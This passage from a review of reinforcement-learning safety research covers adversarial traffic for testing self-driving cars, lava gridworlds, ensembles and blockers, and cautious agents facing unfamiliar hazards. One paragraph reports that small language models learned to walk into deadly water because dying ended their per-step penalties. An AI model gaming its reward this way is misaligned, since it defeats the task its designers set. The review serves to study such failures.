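3. They joined up the critical moments that remained, so that each led directly to the next, and trained the network on those.

When steps are edited out of the training data, information about a crash has to travel back through only a few steps instead of hundreds. In a trial in which the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned a reward for each crash, the editing removed 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. The network learned to cause more crashes from the remaining data, while the same algorithm made no progress when trained on the full data.

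To measure a crash rate, the researchers let most vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic, but had certain vehicles make hostile moves at selected moments. They then weighted each crash using importance sampling. On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car being tested crashed about once in 310 runs in the hostile traffic and once in 6.3 million in the natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate from the hostile traffic matched the natural rate within the precision of the test.

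Measuring the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in natural traffic, enough to produce roughly 30 crashes. With the trained traffic, it took an average of 91,000 runs, about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among simulated vehicles on two test tracks. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each.

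These figures cover test runs but not the training of the traffic. The natural traffic was a simulation built from recorded driving, so weighting recovers the crash rate of that simulation. The simulation included road layouts and the movements of other vehicles, but not the weather. Weighting cannot account for hazards that never occur in the simulation.

Discarding calm moments could also remove the decisions that matter most for foresight. On the unlit road at 60 mph, the driver's last chance to brake in time comes about four seconds before the car would reach the object. A one-second window marks only the last 88 feet as critical, when it is far too late to stop. A longer window would keep the earlier decision, but also many more ordinary moments. Losing early decisions matters less for training hostile traffic, which can cause danger at close range, than for training a driver to avoid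 that danger.

Feng and colleagues left training the car to future study. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving agent against an adversary that can disturb it only a limited number of times. The adversary learns to act when a disturbance is most likely to cause a collision, while the agent learns to balance safety against efficiency. The limit keeps dangerous moments sparse, as they are on real roads, but they still arise more often than they would by chance.

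### Does frequent danger teach the wrong lesson?

The main objection to training with frequent hazards is that the agent learns to expect them. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that trains on roads with patches of ice that are hard to see in advance. If the training includes far more ice than real roads have, the car may learn to drive slowly even in fair weather. If it trains with ice at the true rate, it may do well on average but remain unsafe on ice.

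With a crash penalty of 10,000 points, the fast route averages 9 points per trip at the true hazard rate. If a trainer raises the rate to one in 100, the fast route averages −90 points in training, so the agent learns to take the slow route. In real use, it then earns 8 points per trip instead of an average of 9.

Importance sampling can correct the estimate of what this agent will earn, but the agent will still take the slow route. The trainer has to apply the importance weights during training to correct the policy. If each crash counted only a hundredth as much in the updates, the agent would again value the fast route at about 9.

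The best way to oversample rare events depends on the best decision, which nobody knows at the start. For example, once a driving agent learns to slow down before bends, it stops crashing there, so extra practice on bends becomes less useful. *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025) addresses this difficulty for optimization problems in general.

Frequent hazards in training do not always distort the policy. Jiang and colleagues show that how often a condition appears in training doesn't change the best action if the agent can tell for certain which condition it is in. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agent on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, and its failure rate fell roughly twentyfold. The agent could observe the shape of the track near the car, so it did not have to guess whether a sharp turn was coming.

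Making a hazard more common in training can mislead an agent that has to guess whether the hazard is present. Suppose that one stretch of road in 1,000 is icy, and that icy stretches always shine but 5% of dry ones do too. A shiny stretch then has about a 2% chance of being icy. If half the stretches in training are icy, the chance is 95%, and the agent learns to treat every shiny stretch as icy.

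To correct the policy itself, Jiang and colleagues keep choosing difficult roads but change what the agent learns from them. At each step, their method calculates how likely ice is, given its true frequency and everything the car has observed so far. It draws an imagined situation from those odds, simulates the car's action in it, and trains the agent on the result. While an icy road still looks normal, the agent learns mostly from dry-road outcomes. Once the car starts to slide, ice becomes likely, and the agent learns how to handle it.

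In two test domains, the corrected method learned robust policies where the uncorrected one failed. The corrected method requires a simulator that can restart from any chosen state and a good estimate of how often the hidden conditions really occur.

Even a perfect correction gives the agent the best policy for the true hazard rate, and that policy still accepts small risks. In the two-route example, the agent will still take the fast route. A designer who finds that unacceptable has to raise the penalty or give the agent a different objective, such as CVaR over a very small worst-case fraction of trips.

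## What happens when known hazards appear in new places?

An agent that gets extra practice with a rare hazard learns to handle it where it practiced, but may still fail when the hazard appears somewhere else. Researchers have tested this mostly with lava, by changing its location between training and testing.

### One layout in training, another in the test

In the lava world from AI Safety Gridworlds, the agent must get past a lava lake to reach a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point with every step. A strip of safe floor, the "bridge", crosses the lake. In the training grid, the shortest path runs right beside the lava. For the test, the bridge shifts one cell up or down at random. Leike and colleagues explain in their announcement that the lava can then block the old path, and the agent has to take a slightly longer route.

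Leike and colleagues trained two kinds of agent for a million steps each. Rainbow is an extended version of Q-learning with a neural network, and A2C adjusts its policy directly. In the shifted grid, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5, while an agent that walks safely to the goal scores about 40. The agents behaved erratically, with some running straight at the lava and others bumping into the same wall for the whole episode.

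Lava deaths alone can't explain scores this low. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on the same grid and gave the penalty for entering the lava as 51 points, including the step. An agent that walks into the lava on its second move therefore scores −52, while one that bumps into a wall for all 100 steps scores −100. If every test run had ended in one of these two ways, Rainbow would have died in about 57% of runs and A2C in about 45%. A2C would then have died less often despite its lower average return, so average return is a poor measure of safety in this test.

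The erratic behavior probably comes from how the agents receive the grid as input. The numerical codes for the lava cells never change during training. When the lava moves, some of these codes change for the first time, and they can alter the network's output in ways that training never shaped. An agent that had only memorized its route would have followed the old path without bumping into walls.

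Leike and colleagues describe two ways an agent can pass the test. It can watch for lava at every step and steer around it, or it can take the path that stays farthest from the lava in the training grid, which would protect it from small shifts it doesn't notice. But the reward gives the agent no reason to learn that path, because the lava never moves in training and each extra step loses a point. The researchers also ruled out training on many lava layouts, since the test grid would then resemble the training grids.

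*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a different remedy to the same suite: a shield, which is a separate check that replaces an unsafe action before the agent carries it out. The agent in these experiments observes only its own coordinates, so its observations don't change when the hazard moves. At best, it could learn a route that leaves a wide margin around the hazard. Any further protection has to come from the shield, which needs its own information about where the hazard is.

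### A few training grids instead of one

Training on a single grid is an extreme case. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) studied agents that trained on several grids, but not on every kind they would meet. Each five-by-five grid had one lava cell and one goal. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, lost 1 point for entering the lava, and scored 0 if the episode reached its limit of 50 steps. The researchers counted entering the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time as an acceptable failure.

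The agent saw the whole map in one version, while in the other it started with only part of the map and uncovered more through a 3×3-cell window as it moved. The agents were tested on new grids of the same kind without further learning.

The main comparison was between three methods and a combination of the last two:

- Plain DQN is Q-learning with a neural network that estimates the value of each action.
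- The ensemble consisted of nine DQNs with different random starting weights. It averaged their estimates and took the action with the highest average.
- The blocker was a classifier, a second network that predicted whether an action would end in catastrophe. The agent tried its favorite action first, then the next best if the blocker objected. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended.

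Suppose that moving left leads into lava. Eight networks estimate the value of that move at −0.7, and a ninth wrongly estimates it at +0.9. The average is about −0.5, so an ensemble that acts on the average will probably choose another move, while the ninth network alone might move into the lava. Kenton and colleagues show a real case like this, in which one of the nine networks would have made the fatal move, but averaging helps only when the networks make different mistakes.

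During the DQN's training, the researchers recorded each state and action and whether a catastrophe followed. They trained the blocker, a classifier, on those records after the DQN had finished learning. The agent therefore had to enter lava many times in the simulator before the blocker could keep it out of lava in the test.

Plain DQN still entered the lava on unfamiliar grids after training on 1,000 others. The ensemble and the blocker reduced catastrophes significantly, even with very few training grids, but no method solved every test grid. Agents that saw the full map solved more grids than those with the small window, but their catastrophe rates were similar. This makes sense because the window always includes the cells next to the agent, and the rest of the map mainly helps it find the goal.

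### Why the blocker became a burden

With more than 100 training grids, the agent with the blocker solved fewer test grids than plain DQN, though it still had fewer catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker was too cautious and rejected safe actions, which kept the agent from reaching the goal in some runs.

False alarms could matter more as training improves. Suppose, for illustration, that false alarms make DQN fail one in ten of the runs it would otherwise have completed, and that a quarter of the runs that the blocker saves from lava go on to reach the goal.

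- With few training grids, DQN solves 40% of test grids and enters lava in another 40%. The blocker loses 4 percentage points to false alarms and gains 10 from rescues.
- With many training grids, DQN solves 90% and enters lava in 4%. The blocker loses 9 points and gains 1.

The same blocker, with the same error rate, helps a weak agent finish more grids but causes a strong agent to finish fewer. Kenton and colleagues argue that in the real world, avoiding catastrophes would matter much more than solving most environments, so the loss could be worth it. A designer who can generate more grids could also train the agent on them. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on similar grids in which 10,000 training environments were enough for perfect generalization.

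The blocker works only because the agent, as in cliff walking, can still avoid the hazard when standing next to it. It stops the move that leads directly to harm, but it can't prevent harm that became unavoidable several steps earlier.

### A jump that settles the outcome

CoinRun is a platform game with automatically generated levels, in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin on the right. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava, then trained five agents on each of four sets, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They used PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and limits how much it changes in each update. They then combined the five agents from each set, either by majority vote or by averaging their preferences for each action.

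The combined agents solved about as many unfamiliar levels as a single agent and fell into lava about as often. With 10 training levels, they did only slightly better.

The researchers suspect that timing explains why the results differ from those on the grids. On a grid, the agent enters the lava in the same step as its bad decision. In CoinRun, it jumps and lands in the lava a few steps later. The ensemble keeps combining its members' choices while the agent is in the air, but only the choice to jump affects whether it lands in the lava.

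The rewards are another possible explanation. In CoinRun, the agent earned 5 points for reaching the coin and lost 5 for falling into lava or running out of time. Suppose it has a 20% chance of clearing a gap and reaching the coin. Jumping is worth −3 on average and waiting until time runs out is worth −5, so the agent should jump. With the grid's rewards, the same jump would be worth −0.6 and waiting would be worth 0, so it should wait. Discounting would somewhat reduce CoinRun's penalty for waiting, since it comes later. But some of the falls may have been gambles that the rewards encouraged, and there is no reason to expect an ensemble to prevent those. The experiments also differed in learning method and ensemble size, so the comparison can't show that timing alone was responsible.

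### Using disagreement to call for help

An ensemble that doesn't prevent falls may still give warning of them. Kenton and colleagues had each of the five agents estimate the value of the current state, and combined the estimates into a single signal:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. The standard deviation measures how much the estimates disagree, which the mean doesn't show. Estimates of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same mean as 5, 5, 4, −2 and −2, but only the second set suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. When the signal crosses a threshold, the agent asks a human to step in. A more sensitive threshold catches more catastrophes but wastes more of the human's time.

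The researchers measured this trade-off on 1,000 unfamiliar levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, using the disagreement along with the mean predicted a fall in the next step better than using the mean alone. Adding the disagreement helped less for agents trained on more levels and for predicting a fall within the next ten steps. In general, falls were much easier to predict one step ahead.

In CoinRun, a warning one step before the lava comes too late for a human to save the agent, which is already in the air. A useful warning has to come before the jump, when the signal is less reliable. Kenton and colleagues tested how well the signal predicted falls, but they did not have humans respond to it, so they did not measure how often a warning would prevent a catastrophe.

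### Looking ahead on unfamiliar lava

The agents discussed so far reacted to each state without simulating what would follow. In *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested whether looking ahead helps on new lava maps. They generated a new 8×8 grid for every training episode. The agent started on the left or right edge and had to reach a goal on the opposite edge, and each available cell in between had a 35% chance of containing lava. In the test, the agent had to cross between the top and bottom edges instead, and the chance of lava ranged from 25% to 55%.

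Their agent learned a model that predicts what each action will do. Before every move, it simulated several sequences of actions with the model and took the first step of the most promising one. The model had a bottleneck that selected only a few of the 64 cells for each prediction, eight in the main version. Whether a step forward is safe depends mostly on the cell in front, so a model that ignores the rest of the map should make the same prediction when those other cells change.

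The planner with the bottleneck did best in the unfamiliar grids at every lava density. The same planner without the bottleneck and an agent with no model had matched it on the kind of grid used in training. Zhao and colleagues also tested Dyna, which uses a model to generate extra training examples but doesn't look ahead at test time. Even with a perfect model, Dyna had no significant advantage over the agent without one. Its extra examples came from the familiar kind of grid, whereas the planner could simulate moves on the current map.

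Another result supports this explanation. A planner can use its learned value estimates, which rate how good each state is, to decide which simulated paths to explore first. In the unfamiliar grids, exploring in random order worked significantly better. The value estimates had not transferred well, while the model of what actions do remained useful.

In these grids, touching lava ended the episode with no reward and no additional penalty. The scores therefore measure how well the agents reached the goal, and an agent that wandered without reaching it would score about the same as one that touched the lava.

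Gavenski, Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *When in Doubt, Plan It Out*, used a small language model to plan for an agent in FrozenLake, where the agent has to cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They trained the agent with PPO on 100 maps and tested it on others. They measured its epistemic uncertainty by running its network several times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differed too much, the agent paused for a plan from the language model. The agent followed the plan after a simulator checked that it was safe and complete. The agent could also adopt a finished plan at other times.

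The table gives the average reward, which in FrozenLake is the share of runs that reach the goal.

| Agent | 6×6 maps | 6×6 maps, slippery | 8×8 maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 93% | 64% | 79% |
| Language model alone | 47% | 47% | 42% |
| PPO with checked plans | 98% | 93% | 100% |

PPO's failures on the large maps were almost certainly falls. Its runs there averaged 12.4 steps with little variation, so it can't have wandered until time ran out in a fifth of them. The language model alone did wander, averaging 81 steps on the small maps without slipping.

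The checking probably accounts for most of the system's success, since the language model failed more than half the time by itself. On the slippery maps, a rival method that consulted a language model for about as many of its actions, but asked for one action at a time, reached the goal in only 53% of runs. Gavenski and colleagues wrote the simulator's rules of movement by hand, so their system didn't have to learn from its falls what a hole does. The test therefore mainly shows the value of looking ahead when those rules are available.

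### Language models that know what lava is

Large language models have learned from text that lava is dangerous. Çağatan and Zhao gave four of them the lava world as a grid of letters, with L for lava. The instructions named the agent's symbol and the four possible moves but did not mention the goal or any danger. With no training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged −34, Qwen3-235B-Thinking −7 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct −55, out of a maximum of about 40.

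Çağatan and Zhao describe two GPT-5-mini runs, one that scored 40 by reaching the goal and one that scored −55 by entering the lava. If these scores are typical, GPT-5-mini reached the goal in about one run in five, Qwen3-235B-Thinking in about half of its runs, and Qwen3-235B-Instruct in almost none. These models all date from 2025, so newer ones may perform differently.

In its fatal run, GPT-5-mini moved below the row of lava and started walking right to come up on the far side. Then it miscounted the columns, concluded that it was under the gap, and moved up into the lava. It had recognized the lava and the need to go around it, but it was wrong about its own position. Rainbow and A2C may never have learned what the code for lava meant, so similar scores can result from very different failures.

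The researchers also trained four smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the grid. Before training, the smallest and the largest scored −52 every time, which is the score for entering the lava on the second move. All four learned to solve the task, and their validation scores were close to their training scores throughout.

This is a weaker test of transfer than the original. A language model that hasn't trained on the grid has no old layout to unlearn. If the model trains on the shifted layouts, they are no longer new to it, which is why Leike and colleagues allowed only one layout in training.

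### Old places, new meanings

In all these tests, a hazard has the same effect wherever it is placed. Kenton and colleagues state this condition explicitly. Their agent first meets the dangers in a simulator and is then tested on whether it can avoid the same dangers in a new arrangement. The tests therefore measure whether an agent can apply what it knows about a hazard to a new position, not how it would treat a hazard whose harm it has never experienced.

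In *NovelGridworlds*, Goel, Tatiya and colleagues make a familiar object dangerous instead of moving a known hazard. In one task, an agent collects sticks and string to craft a bow on a ten-by-ten board surrounded by harmless walls. In the "fire-wall" variant, the walls stay in place but kill the agent if it goes near them. A PPO agent completed the original task in 92% of tests and the variant in none, even after about two million further training steps.

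The reward may have made recovery harder. It gave 10 points for an ingredient, 50 for the bow and −1 for every other step, and Goel and colleagues list no penalty for dying. An agent that died after five steps could lose only 5 points, while one that wandered for 200 steps lost 200. Çağatan and Zhao saw small language models in another grid learn to walk into deadly water because dying ended the per-step penalties.

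The penalty for hitting a hazard can also change while the hazard's location and effect stay the same. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid with obstacles in which the agent may start from a different side, the obstacles may begin to move, or the rewards may change, with only one of these changing at a time. Before the rewards change, hitting an obstacle carries the same penalty as taking 100,000 steps. Afterwards, it carries the same penalty as taking ten. An agent that still makes a long detour has recognized the obstacle but is acting on the old penalty.

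*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) tests agents in LavaGrid, an environment designed so that an agent learns nothing about other squares by entering lava on one. Lava on one square might stand for a dog in front of a car, and lava on the next for a patch of ice. The agent can't see the lava, so it can only remember each mistake and avoid repeating it. There are 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of lava, too many for the agent to experience them all.

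## Can an agent be cautious about a hazard it has never been punished for?

In LavaGrid, an agent learns to avoid a hidden hazard only by running into it. But to be safe, a driver who meets snow for the first time has to slow down without ever having skidded, simply because it is unclear what the car will do.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues (preprint 2021, journal version October 2025) tried to build an agent that is cautious about hazards it has never been punished for. The agent trains with rewards in a familiar environment, then has to behave sensibly from the first step in a novel one, where it receives no rewards. The researchers give it no list of dangerous states and no built-in safe action, so it has to work out for itself which behavior is cautious.

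They had three human habits in mind: asking for oversight when it is available, choosing the more certain of two equally promising options, and preferring situations where mistakes do less harm. They saw all three as ways of avoiding risks that come from a lack of knowledge.

### Why guarding against bad luck is not enough

In their simplest task, the agent sees a picture of a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of the actions stand for the digits 0 to 9, and each earns 1 point if it matches the picture and nothing otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25 points. The researchers call it asking for help, although the agent sees only numbered actions. After training on 60,000 digits, the agent sees a picture of something else, such as a boot.

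Asking for help is the sensible choice, since it has earned a reward every time, whatever the picture. But an agent that predicts the reward of each action and takes the action with the highest prediction will rarely ask. A neural network trained on digits makes more or less arbitrary predictions about a boot, and only one of its ten digit predictions has to exceed 0.25, the reward for asking for help. Single networks that chose actions this way asked for help with fewer than 2% of clothing pictures.

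Risk aversion does not help if the agent guards only against random variation in reward. In this task, the same action on the same picture always earns the same reward. If a network predicts 0.8 points for calling the boot a 7, the mean and the 5% CVaR of the predicted reward are both 0.8, so a risk-averse agent that relies on the network makes the same choice as a risk-neutral one. The risk-averse agent becomes cautious only if it also accounts for epistemic uncertainty, the possibility that the prediction itself is wrong.

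An agent driving on snow for the first time has the same problem. An agent can also make the opposite error. If it measures how much its returns vary but not what causes the variation, it will avoid familiar gambles as well as unfamiliar situations.

A designer could instead train a detector for unfamiliar pictures and program the agent to ask for help whenever the detector finds one. That would work well here, but the designer has to know a safe action in advance. Stopping a car, for example, may be safe in an empty car park but dangerous on a motorway.

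### Comparing many guesses about the reward

Mohammedalamen and colleagues represent the agent's ignorance with a very large ensemble. Their method, k-of-N counterfactual regret minimization, then looks for a policy that does well even if the less favorable networks are right:

1. Train 2,000 networks to predict rewards in the familiar environment. They all learn from the same examples, but each starts with different random weights and sees the examples in a different order.
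2. Start with a random policy for the environment in which the agent now has to act.
3. Draw N networks from the ensemble, and calculate what the current policy would earn if each of them were right.
4. Keep the k networks under which the policy does worst, and average their rewards.
5. In every state, calculate how much more each action would earn than the current policy under those averaged rewards. This difference is the action's regret. Add it to the action's total from earlier rounds.
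6. Update the policy so that it chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals, a rule known as regret matching.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until there have been 100 rounds.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain in the preprint that the ensemble needs 2,000 networks because the method draws N = 20 new ones in each of the 100 rounds.

The networks make nearly the same predictions for familiar pictures because they all had to fit the same rewards. For a boot, nothing in training forces them to agree. This invented example has four networks and only two of the eleven actions:

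| Network | Predicted reward for "7" | Predicted reward for help |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.25 |

The average prediction for "7" is 0.45, so an agent that uses the average calls the boot a 7. An agent with k = 2 averages only networks C and D, which gives 0.1, so it asks for help. An agent with k = 1 uses only D and also asks for help.

The example works because all four networks predict about the same reward for help. The preprint explains that real networks would do this too, because the reward for help never depends on the picture and training usually favors small weights. The weights that link the picture to this prediction therefore shrink towards zero, leaving a constant of about 0.25. The agent can learn that help is safe from this constant reward, without being told.

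The ratio k/N sets the degree of caution. When k equals N, the method optimizes the average over the networks. As k/N falls, it comes closer to planning for the worst case. When N is small, the method only roughly matches CVaR at the fraction k/N. For example, 1-of-20 corresponds to CVaR at 5%, but the worst of 20 randomly drawn networks lies outside the worst 5% of the ensemble about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

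The algorithm already existed for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Mohammedalamen and colleagues extended it to tasks with no fixed end, such as driving along an endless road. They proved that the extended version still approaches the best policy for the chosen degree of caution, provided that only the rewards are uncertain.

### Boots, shirts and letters

The researchers tested the agent on pictures of clothing and on handwritten letters. They calculated either one policy for all the pictures or a separate policy for each. The table shows how often the agent asked for help.

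| Agent | Clothing | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | about 2% | about 1% |
| 1-of-20, all pictures together | 29% | 6% |
| 1-of-20, one picture at a time | 89% | 68% |

The last two rows differ because of how the method picks the most pessimistic network. When it handles all the pictures together, it picks the network that is most pessimistic on average. That network may be pessimistic about shirts but optimistic about boots, so the agent misjudges many of the boots. When the method handles one boot at a time, it can pick the network that is most pessimistic about that boot.

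This caution did little harm to performance on familiar digits. When the 1-of-20 agent handled them one at a time, it still named about 97% correctly and asked for help with just under 3%.

When the agent didn't ask for help with a letter, the letter usually resembled a digit, such as *o*, *s*, *i* or *z*. That is harmless in this task, but it suggests a weakness, because the networks disagree only about inputs that look unfamiliar. A patch of black ice that looks like wet asphalt might cause no disagreement, and the agent would then drive over it at its usual speed.

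A second task removed the help action and made the rewards depend on the digit. Correctly naming digit *a* earned *a* + 1 points, and wrongly naming it lost (*a* + 2)/9. A random guess therefore lost 0.1 points on average, whichever digit the agent named. But naming 9 either won 10 points or lost 1.22, while naming 0 either won 1 or lost 0.22. No action was safe, so the agent had to discover that some mistakes lost fewer points than others. When shown clothing, agents with more cautious settings named lower digits.

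A third task brought back the help action but made it the worst choice whenever a signal showed that help was unavailable. The cautious agents often asked for help when it was available, but when it wasn't, they never asked and went back to naming low digits. This is good evidence that they had not simply learned a habit of asking for help.

The agents' caution also depended on the reward for asking for help. When asking earned 0.5 points instead of 0.25, they asked for help with almost every unfamiliar picture, but the 1-of-20 agent also asked for help with nearly 8% of familiar digits. When asking earned only 0.1 points, they asked less often.

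The agent's caution also depended on its training data. A repeat of the first task used slightly noisy rewards and only 1% of the digits. This time, more cautious settings no longer made the agent ask for help more often. The networks had seen too few examples to learn that help always gave about the same reward, so they were uncertain about the safe option too.

### The driving grid

The researchers then applied the method to a task in which actions have consequences over several steps. The agent drives along an endless two-lane road with a shoulder on each side. It sees two cells ahead and travels at 0 to 3 cells per step. On each step it can accelerate by one, brake by one, keep its speed, or change lanes to the left or right. It can change lanes only while it is moving. Each half of the board has at most one obstacle.

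The rewards are:

- +1 for each cell the car moves forward
- −2 for each off-road cell
- −2 times the car's speed for hitting an obstacle.

Driving on the shoulder therefore loses points overall, since the car gains 1 point and loses 2 for each cell there. The car loses 6 points for hitting an obstacle at top speed, as many as it earns in two steps, and the drive then continues. The top speed is deliberately one cell more than the car can see, as with the car at 60 mph on low beams.

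During training, the obstacles stay on the shoulders, so driving at full speed is the best policy. In the test, they also appear on the road, and the agent has never experienced the penalty for hitting one there.

The training examples include collisions on the shoulder, but they don't show whether obstacles are harmful everywhere or only there. Some networks therefore predict a penalty for hitting an obstacle on the road, while others predict little or none.

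### When full speed stops paying

A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows how these predictions could affect the car's speed. It assumes that the car can always steer around an obstacle it sees without losing distance. At speed 2, the car sees every cell it is about to cross, so it never hits anything and earns 2 points per step. At speed 3, it can't see the third cell. If that cell contains an obstacle with probability q, the average reward per step is

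3 − 6q.

This equals 2 when q = 1/6. With the true penalty, full speed therefore stops paying once the hidden cell contains an obstacle in more than one step out of six. If the agent expects a penalty of C points instead of 6, the break-even point is 1/C:

| Expected penalty at speed 3 | Full speed stops paying when the hidden cell is blocked in more than |
|---|---|
| 0 points | never |
| 3 points | 1 step in 3 |
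| 6 points | 1 step in 6 |
| 60 points | 1 step in 60 |

Suppose half the networks predict the full penalty of 6 points and half predict none. An agent that averages them expects a penalty of 3 and slows down only if the hidden cell is blocked in more than a third of steps. A 1-of-20 agent, which draws 20 networks and acts on the most pessimistic, will almost certainly draw at least one that predicts 6, so it slows down if the cell is blocked in more than a sixth of steps. If the cell is blocked in a quarter of steps, only the 1-of-20 agent slows down.

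By the same calculation, if the hidden cell is blocked in only one step out of 100, slowing down is worthwhile only if the agent expects a collision penalty of more than 100 points. An agent that knew the true penalty would keep driving at full speed and accept the occasional collision. But if the agent can steer around a visible obstacle without losing points, even a small expected penalty is reason enough to do so.

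### What the drivers did

The researchers compared six degrees of caution, from 1-of-20 to 20-of-20, with five runs each. The more cautious drivers went more slowly, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds. The drivers that ignored uncertainty almost always went at full speed, as they had in the familiar grid.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues attribute this to disagreement within the ensemble. Every network had learned that driving fast on the road earns points, but only some predicted that the penalty on the shoulder would also apply on the road. Averaging can hide those predictions of a penalty, while a cautious setting gives them more weight. Driving slower also reduces the worst loss the agent has to consider, because the penalty for a collision grows with speed.

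The result shows that an agent can slow down for a danger without anyone labeling the danger or telling it that slow driving is safe. It is less clear how much more the agent did than apply what it had learned elsewhere. The networks had been trained on many collisions on the shoulder, and a network trained with no examples of obstacles causing harm would have been much less likely to predict a penalty.

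The method also can't be more pessimistic than the networks in its ensemble. If one in 20 possible networks predicts harm, an ensemble of 20 drawn at random has about a 64% chance of including at least one that does. If only one in 1,000 does, the chance is about 2%, and the agent will mostly plan as if the obstacle were harmless. The share of networks that predict harm depends on their design and random starting weights, not on how dangerous the obstacle is.

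The novel grid has no official reward, so the researchers judged caution by speed and collisions. Fewer and slower collisions are clearly better, but without a reward to score the drivers, it is hard to tell whether one drove more slowly than the danger warranted.

### What the agent already knew

The agent was uncertain only about rewards. To plan in the novel grid, it used the exact probability of every outcome of each action, including where obstacles might appear. This leaves out much of the danger of snow, which lengthens a car's stopping distance and so changes what braking does. The method assumes the agent knows what braking does and is unsure only how bad a collision would be. The researchers call this a strong assumption. Without it, they say, the agent would apparently need policies that depend on everything that has happened so far, which are much harder to compute.

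The method also keeps a separate entry for every state and calculates exactly how well the policy performs under each network. Even for this small grid, training the ensemble took 833 hours of processor time, although each set of 100 rounds took about three minutes. The researchers suggest replacing the table with a neural network and the exact calculation with an approximate one, as others have done with related algorithms.

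In the driving grid, the agent has to look only a few steps ahead, because a car at top speed can stop with three braking actions. On a large enough Racetrack map, by contrast, the last chance to brake can come ten steps before the crash. The main difficulty in the driving grid is recognizing that an obstacle on the road might matter. Once an agent does, planning around it is fairly easy.

### A short cut with too few observations

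In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) tested a driver that is uncertain about the chance of a crash rather than its penalty. The car moves one cell per step through a grid with 64 free cells. The driver loses 1 point per step and earns 40 for reaching the goal. A crash loses 8 points and ends the drive.

The direct route takes 8 steps and crosses three hazard cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so the total chance of crashing is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A detour takes 26 steps and is safe. The direct route earns 20.4 points on average and the detour earns 14, so an agent that maximizes its average return should take the direct route even if it knows the exact odds.

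The agent has to plan its route from a fixed set of observations. It has 1,000 observations of each ordinary cell, all without a crash, but only between 1 and 50 of each hazard cell. The researchers compared three agents:

- The first estimates each cell's crash probability by dividing crashes by observations, then maximizes its average return.
- The second uses the same estimates but minimizes its losses in the worst 10% of drives, which is CVaR at 10%.
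- The third also looks at the worst 10%, but replaces each estimate with a range of plausible crash probabilities and plans for the worst values in those ranges. The researchers call such a range a credal set.

The first agent nearly always drove through the hazard. The second did so while it had few observations and switched to the detour when it had more. The third always took the detour and never crashed.

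The second agent fails because a short record often contains no crashes. With four observations, a hazard cell has a 66% chance of showing no crashes, and the agent then estimates the cell's crash probability at zero. If the whole route looks perfectly safe, the agent expects the worst 10% of drives to go as well as the rest, so its risk aversion has no effect. It accounts for chance in how a drive turns out, but not for the possibility that its estimated crash probabilities are wrong.

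To find the range, the third agent keeps every crash probability that explains the observations at least 15% as well as the best estimate does. After n observations without a crash, it therefore keeps every p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.15.

This is the calculation behind the rule of three, with 15% in place of 5%. The highest plausible crash probability is 85% after one observation without a crash, 21% after eight and 9% after twenty. The agent treats a cell as potentially dangerous until it has enough evidence that the cell is safe.

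On a larger map, the direct route crossed twelve hazard cells and had a crash probability of about 13.5%. The second agent took this route in every test when it had 67 or fewer observations per hazard cell. With 90 observations, it still crossed the hazard in 73% of tests, and it was safe only with 167 or more. The third agent took the detour every time, even with a single observation per cell.

### How much of this is caution about the unknown?

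The third agent's perfect record is less informative than it looks, because the agent would have taken the detour in every test on the small map even if the hazard cells had been harmless. After 50 crash-free observations of each hazard cell, the highest plausible crash probability is still about 3.7% per cell and 11% across all three. At that probability, the worst 10% of drives would all be crashes, so the agent would still avoid the direct route. The experiment shows that the agent avoids a danger it has barely observed, but not that it can learn to stop avoiding something safe.

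The agent's task is also easier than that of the driver in the snow. The agent keeps a separate count of observations for each cell, so it can identify rarely observed cells without having to recognize an unfamiliar scene. It also doesn't have to act early to stay safe, because the car has no momentum and can turn away from a hazard cell even when right next to it.

Löhr and colleagues also mean something different by caution than Mohammedalamen and colleagues do. The k-of-N driver guards against mistaken beliefs about rewards, but it averages over chance events and so accepts ordinary bad luck. If it had the exact crash probabilities in the grid with the detour, it would take the direct route, which averages 20.4 points against 14 for the detour. The agent with credal sets would still take the detour because it is also averse to risks whose probabilities it knows. A designer who considers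 a 27% crash rate unacceptable needs both kinds of caution, or a much larger penalty for crashing.

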